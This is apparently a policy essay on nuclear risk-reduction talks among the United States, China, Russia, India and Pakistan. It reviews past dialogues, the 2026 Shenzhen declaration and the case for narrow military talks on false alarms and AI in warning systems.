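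The Pentagon calls the group's meetings annual, but the ministry counted this one as the fourth. A group with nearly the same name first met in October 2020. If the count starts there, the two sides have met four times in six years.

In September, the Chinese government said that the US and Chinese militaries would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". Neither account of the November meeting reports that they had signed it, or mentions AI or nuclear weapons. Both delegation leaders work on foreign relations. Officers from US Strategic Command and China's Rocket Force, who would know first-hand what happens inside their forces during an alarm, are not publicly known to have taken part.

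The Chinese and US militaries have met more regularly to discuss encounters at sea and in the air. They held a session in Hawaii in May and another in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, on the same days as the Shenzhen summits. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that in Shanghai they reviewed how both sides had followed agreed rules of behaviour over the past year and chose topics for 2027. Commanders have also resumed contact. The head of China's Eastern Theatre Command, which would fight any war over Taiwan, and the head of US forces in the Pacific met in Canada in August. UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* describes this as their first such talks in person for two years.

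These maritime talks have a calendar, agreed rules and a yearly review of compliance, all of which the AI dialogue still lacks. The crisis-communication group could add an agenda item on what each side would do if software interfered with nuclear command. This would be easier than building a new forum, and it would put the question to military officers. Beijing might object, with some justification, that this let Washington restart the suspended nuclear talks under another name.

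### Washington and Moscow

The United States and Russia had a more serious forum for about seven months. Presidents Biden and Putin launched a strategic stability dialogue at Geneva in June 2021, and delegations led by the US deputy secretary of state, Wendy Sherman, and the Russian deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, met in July and September. They set up two working groups, one on principles for future arms control and the other on "capabilities and actions with strategic effects". The second title was broad enough to include missile defence, long-range conventional weapons, cyber operations and, in time, AI.

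In December 2021 Russia published two draft treaties that would have barred NATO from expanding further and required it to withdraw forces from eastern Europe. US and Russian delegations discussed the drafts at an extraordinary session of their Strategic Stability Dialogue on 10 January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February, and the United States halted the dialogue.

New START also provided for a joint commission of the two countries to meet at least twice a year on compliance questions. Russia postponed the session due to open in Cairo in November 2022 and suspended its participation in the treaty three months later. In September 2025 Putin offered to keep to the treaty's limits for a year after it expired if the United States did the same. Trump at first called this a good idea, but when the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 he rejected an extension and called for a new and better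 agreement. The expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without treaty limits.

Governments also lose knowledge of each other during long gaps between talks. At a hypothetical turnover rate of a quarter each year, only about 24% of the officials who know their counterparts would remain after five years. Nearly five years have passed since Sherman and Ryabkov's last session. Almost all of the spread of language models into military staffs has happened in that time, so few American officials are likely to have discussed it with a Russian.

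Moscow refuses to discuss nuclear weapons alone. Russian officials argue that they cannot discuss limits with a government that arms Ukraine, expands its missile defences and ignores British and French nuclear weapons. Some of this is bargaining, but part of the argument is militarily sound because conventional weapons now threaten nuclear forces. In May 2024, Ukrainian drones struck a Russian early-warning radar near Armavir, and in June 2025 they destroyed bombers that can carry nuclear weapons. Such attacks are among the likelier causes of a false alarm, so a discussion of Russian warning systems would be incomplete without them.

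Russia could end the attacks by ending the war it started, so its complaint doesn't entitle it to a political concession in exchange for talks. But the complaint is a reason to widen the agenda. The Biden administration held that the two sides could discuss nuclear risks separately from the war, which meant asking Russia to set aside the events most likely to create those risks.

### Five powers, then three

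The five nuclear-weapon states recognised by the NPT (China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States) have consulted as a group since 2009, with a rotating chair. Their most tangible product is a glossary of nuclear terms, which they published in 2015 after several years of work led by China. The glossary shows that rivals can agree on definitions, though slowly.

On 3 January 2022 the five nuclear-weapon states issued their best-known statement, which affirms that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought (Últimas Noticias, *Rusia, China, EEUU, Gran Bretaña y Francia acuerdan evitar una guerra nuclear*). Each state also said it intended to maintain and strengthen its measures against the unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons, and repeated that it did not aim its weapons at any other state. Less than eight weeks later Russia invaded Ukraine, and Putin ordered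 his nuclear forces onto a special alert. The group has since met mainly at expert level. Three of its members promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions, and China accepted a narrower version in 2024, but the five have never jointly adopted either commitment.

The trilateral summit in Shenzhen produced another declaration on 19 November 2026. Infobae's *El texto completo de la “Declaración sobre la paz* (2026) prints it in full. Its four points commit Trump, Xi and Putin to:

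- support reform of the United Nations;
- increase supplies of refined petroleum products;
- uphold the immunity of state officials, with a warning that the International Criminal Court must not abuse its powers;
- reaffirm that nuclear war must never be fought, and hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

The leaders set no date for the dialogue and named nobody to conduct it. Reuters noted that they announced no arms-control commitments. It also reported Putin's concession that the declaration had no ambitious goals and that nobody would have to comply with its decisions. HotNews.ro's *Ce prevede „declarația de pace” în patru puncte difuzată de China* reported that the Guardian was unsure whether the declaration was a joint text or a Chinese communiqué. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026), the Kremlin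 also issued it, which makes a joint text more likely.

The leaders' statement does not mention AI. Press coverage before the summit had suggested that the three governments were exploring a clause on it, but there is no public confirmation that they discussed one. Newsbomb's *“A nuclear war must not be fought”* (2026) lists AI among the subjects the leaders left out, along with the war in Ukraine. The new statement adds only a promise to talk to the 2022 version, and it drops the passage about preventing unauthorised or unintended use of nuclear weapons, which is the part most directly relevant to AI.

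The three-power format is awkward for all three governments. Russia has long insisted that Britain and France belong in any wider negotiation, but neither was in Shenzhen. The United States faces two governments that often side with each other. Dawn's *Xi and Putin unite in criticism of US on nuclear, security issues* reports that the two leaders met in Beijing in May, days after Trump left, and jointly criticised American policy.

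China argues that the United States and Russia should cut their arsenals first because theirs are much larger. The United States has roughly 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile, Russia roughly 4,300 and China at least 600. If all three cut by a third, the United States would keep about 2,470 and China 400, so the American stockpile would still be about six times as large. Equal ceilings would suit China better, but a ceiling high enough for the other two to accept would let China build hundreds or thousands more warheads. If it did, the United States would face two rivals, each with as many warheads as it had.

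China also argues that promises about use matter more than the number of weapons. It has pledged since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first, and in 2024 it proposed that all five recognised powers sign a treaty making the same promise to one another. American officials answer that nobody could verify such a promise and that it would worry allies who rely on the threat of nuclear use. In Shenzhen, Xi called for the complete prohibition and destruction of nuclear weapons, though China's arsenal has grown quickly in recent years.

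These disputes are about limits on weapons. Officers from three countries could still compare how they check a warning without giving up any warheads or changing the ratios between their arsenals. The declaration promises talks on "nuclear risks" but sets no agenda, so a modest first meeting on false alarms and AI would fit its wording.

### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan perhaps need stability talks the most and have the least existing dialogue to build on. Missiles fired across their border arrive within minutes, so either side may have to assess an attack before its leader can make a phone call. Neither country belongs to the NPT, so the five-power group does not include them.

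Some old arrangements between India and Pakistan still work. Under a 1988 agreement, they promise not to attack each other's nuclear facilities and exchange lists of those facilities every 1 January. They have exchanged lists every year since 1992, including in January 2026, eight months after their air forces and missile units had fought. Their directors of military operations also speak by hotline, and a call between them ended the fighting on 10 May 2025.

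India and Pakistan once planned much broader talks. In February 1999 their foreign secretaries signed a memorandum at Lahore committing the two governments to consult on security concepts and nuclear doctrines. Within three months India discovered that Pakistani troops had crossed the line dividing Kashmir near Kargil, and the two countries fought for most of the early summer. Nuclear experts from both sides began meeting in 2004 and produced agreements on missile tests and nuclear accidents. Their last formal round was in December 2012.

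India stays out of stability talks with Pakistan mainly because of terrorism. Prime Minister Narendra Modi said after the 2025 fighting that terror and talks could not go together. Indian officials also point out that their forces have to deter China, so India cannot accept limits designed only with Pakistan in mind. Pakistan, the weaker side in a conventional war, has for years proposed a "strategic restraint regime" that would cover conventional forces and the dispute over Kashmir as well as nuclear weapons. India sees this as a way for Pakistan to reopen the Kashmir dispute and use the nuclear threat to shield armed groups.

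When India fired BrahMos missiles in May 2025, Pakistan had less than a minute to judge what they carried, by one official's account. Experts from the two countries could hold narrow talks on which Indian missiles never carry nuclear warheads, and on whether either side lets software classify an incoming missile without a person involved. Pakistan would not just take India's word, but it would have years rather than seconds to compare what it heard with its own intelligence.

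### Do talks reward bad conduct?

One objection to talks is that they reward a government for behaving badly. Andrew Harding of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative US think tank, argued before the September summit that Washington should judge the meeting by whether China made measurable progress on its earlier commitments and whether Trump preserved American leverage (Harding (2026), in *Xi Comes to Washington*). Events in Shenzhen give this view some support. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute in London thought that Putin had "gained credibility and escape from pariah status", and Putin conceded nothing on Ukraine in return.

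That prestige came from presidents meeting in front of cameras. Talks between colonels about alarm procedures confer very little of it, so a government could refuse summits with an aggressor and still continue the military talks.

Withholding talks is also a weak punishment. China suspended nuclear talks with the United States in 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan, but the sales continued. The United States halted its talks with Russia in 2022 over the invasion of Ukraine, but the war continued. In both cases, the government that suspended talks lost a source of information about its rival. A boycott might work against a state that badly wanted the talks, but such a state is also the most likely to use them well.

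The other charge, that talks replace action, has more historical support. In 1971 Senator Mike Mansfield tried to halve the number of American troops in Europe. Opponents argued that the United States should not make cuts on its own that it might trade for concessions from Moscow, and the Senate rejected his proposal. Negotiations on mutual troop cuts in central Europe opened in Vienna in 1973 and continued for more than 15 years without producing a treaty.

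A government could also use a dialogue on AI as an excuse for inaction. Asked why it had not tested its warning software for automation bias, it might reply that it was discussing the matter with Beijing. Daryl Kimball's response to the Shenzhen declaration, that "we need much more than rhetoric", applies to such a case. Steps such as a fail-safe review make a state safer whatever its rival does, so a government has no reason to hold them back as bargaining chips. It could also require officials to explain to their legislature what the meetings are for if a year of them produces neither an agreed definition nor a changed procedure.

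The Vienna talks still helped later negotiations. By the time they closed in February 1989, a generation of diplomats and officers had argued over how to count troops and what inspectors should see. New negotiations on conventional forces in Europe opened the next month, with more countries and a wider scope, and produced a treaty in 20 months. The main reason for the quick agreement was Gorbachev's decision to cut Soviet forces, but the negotiators also already knew how the other side defined terms such as "tank", so they did not have to spend the first few years working this out.
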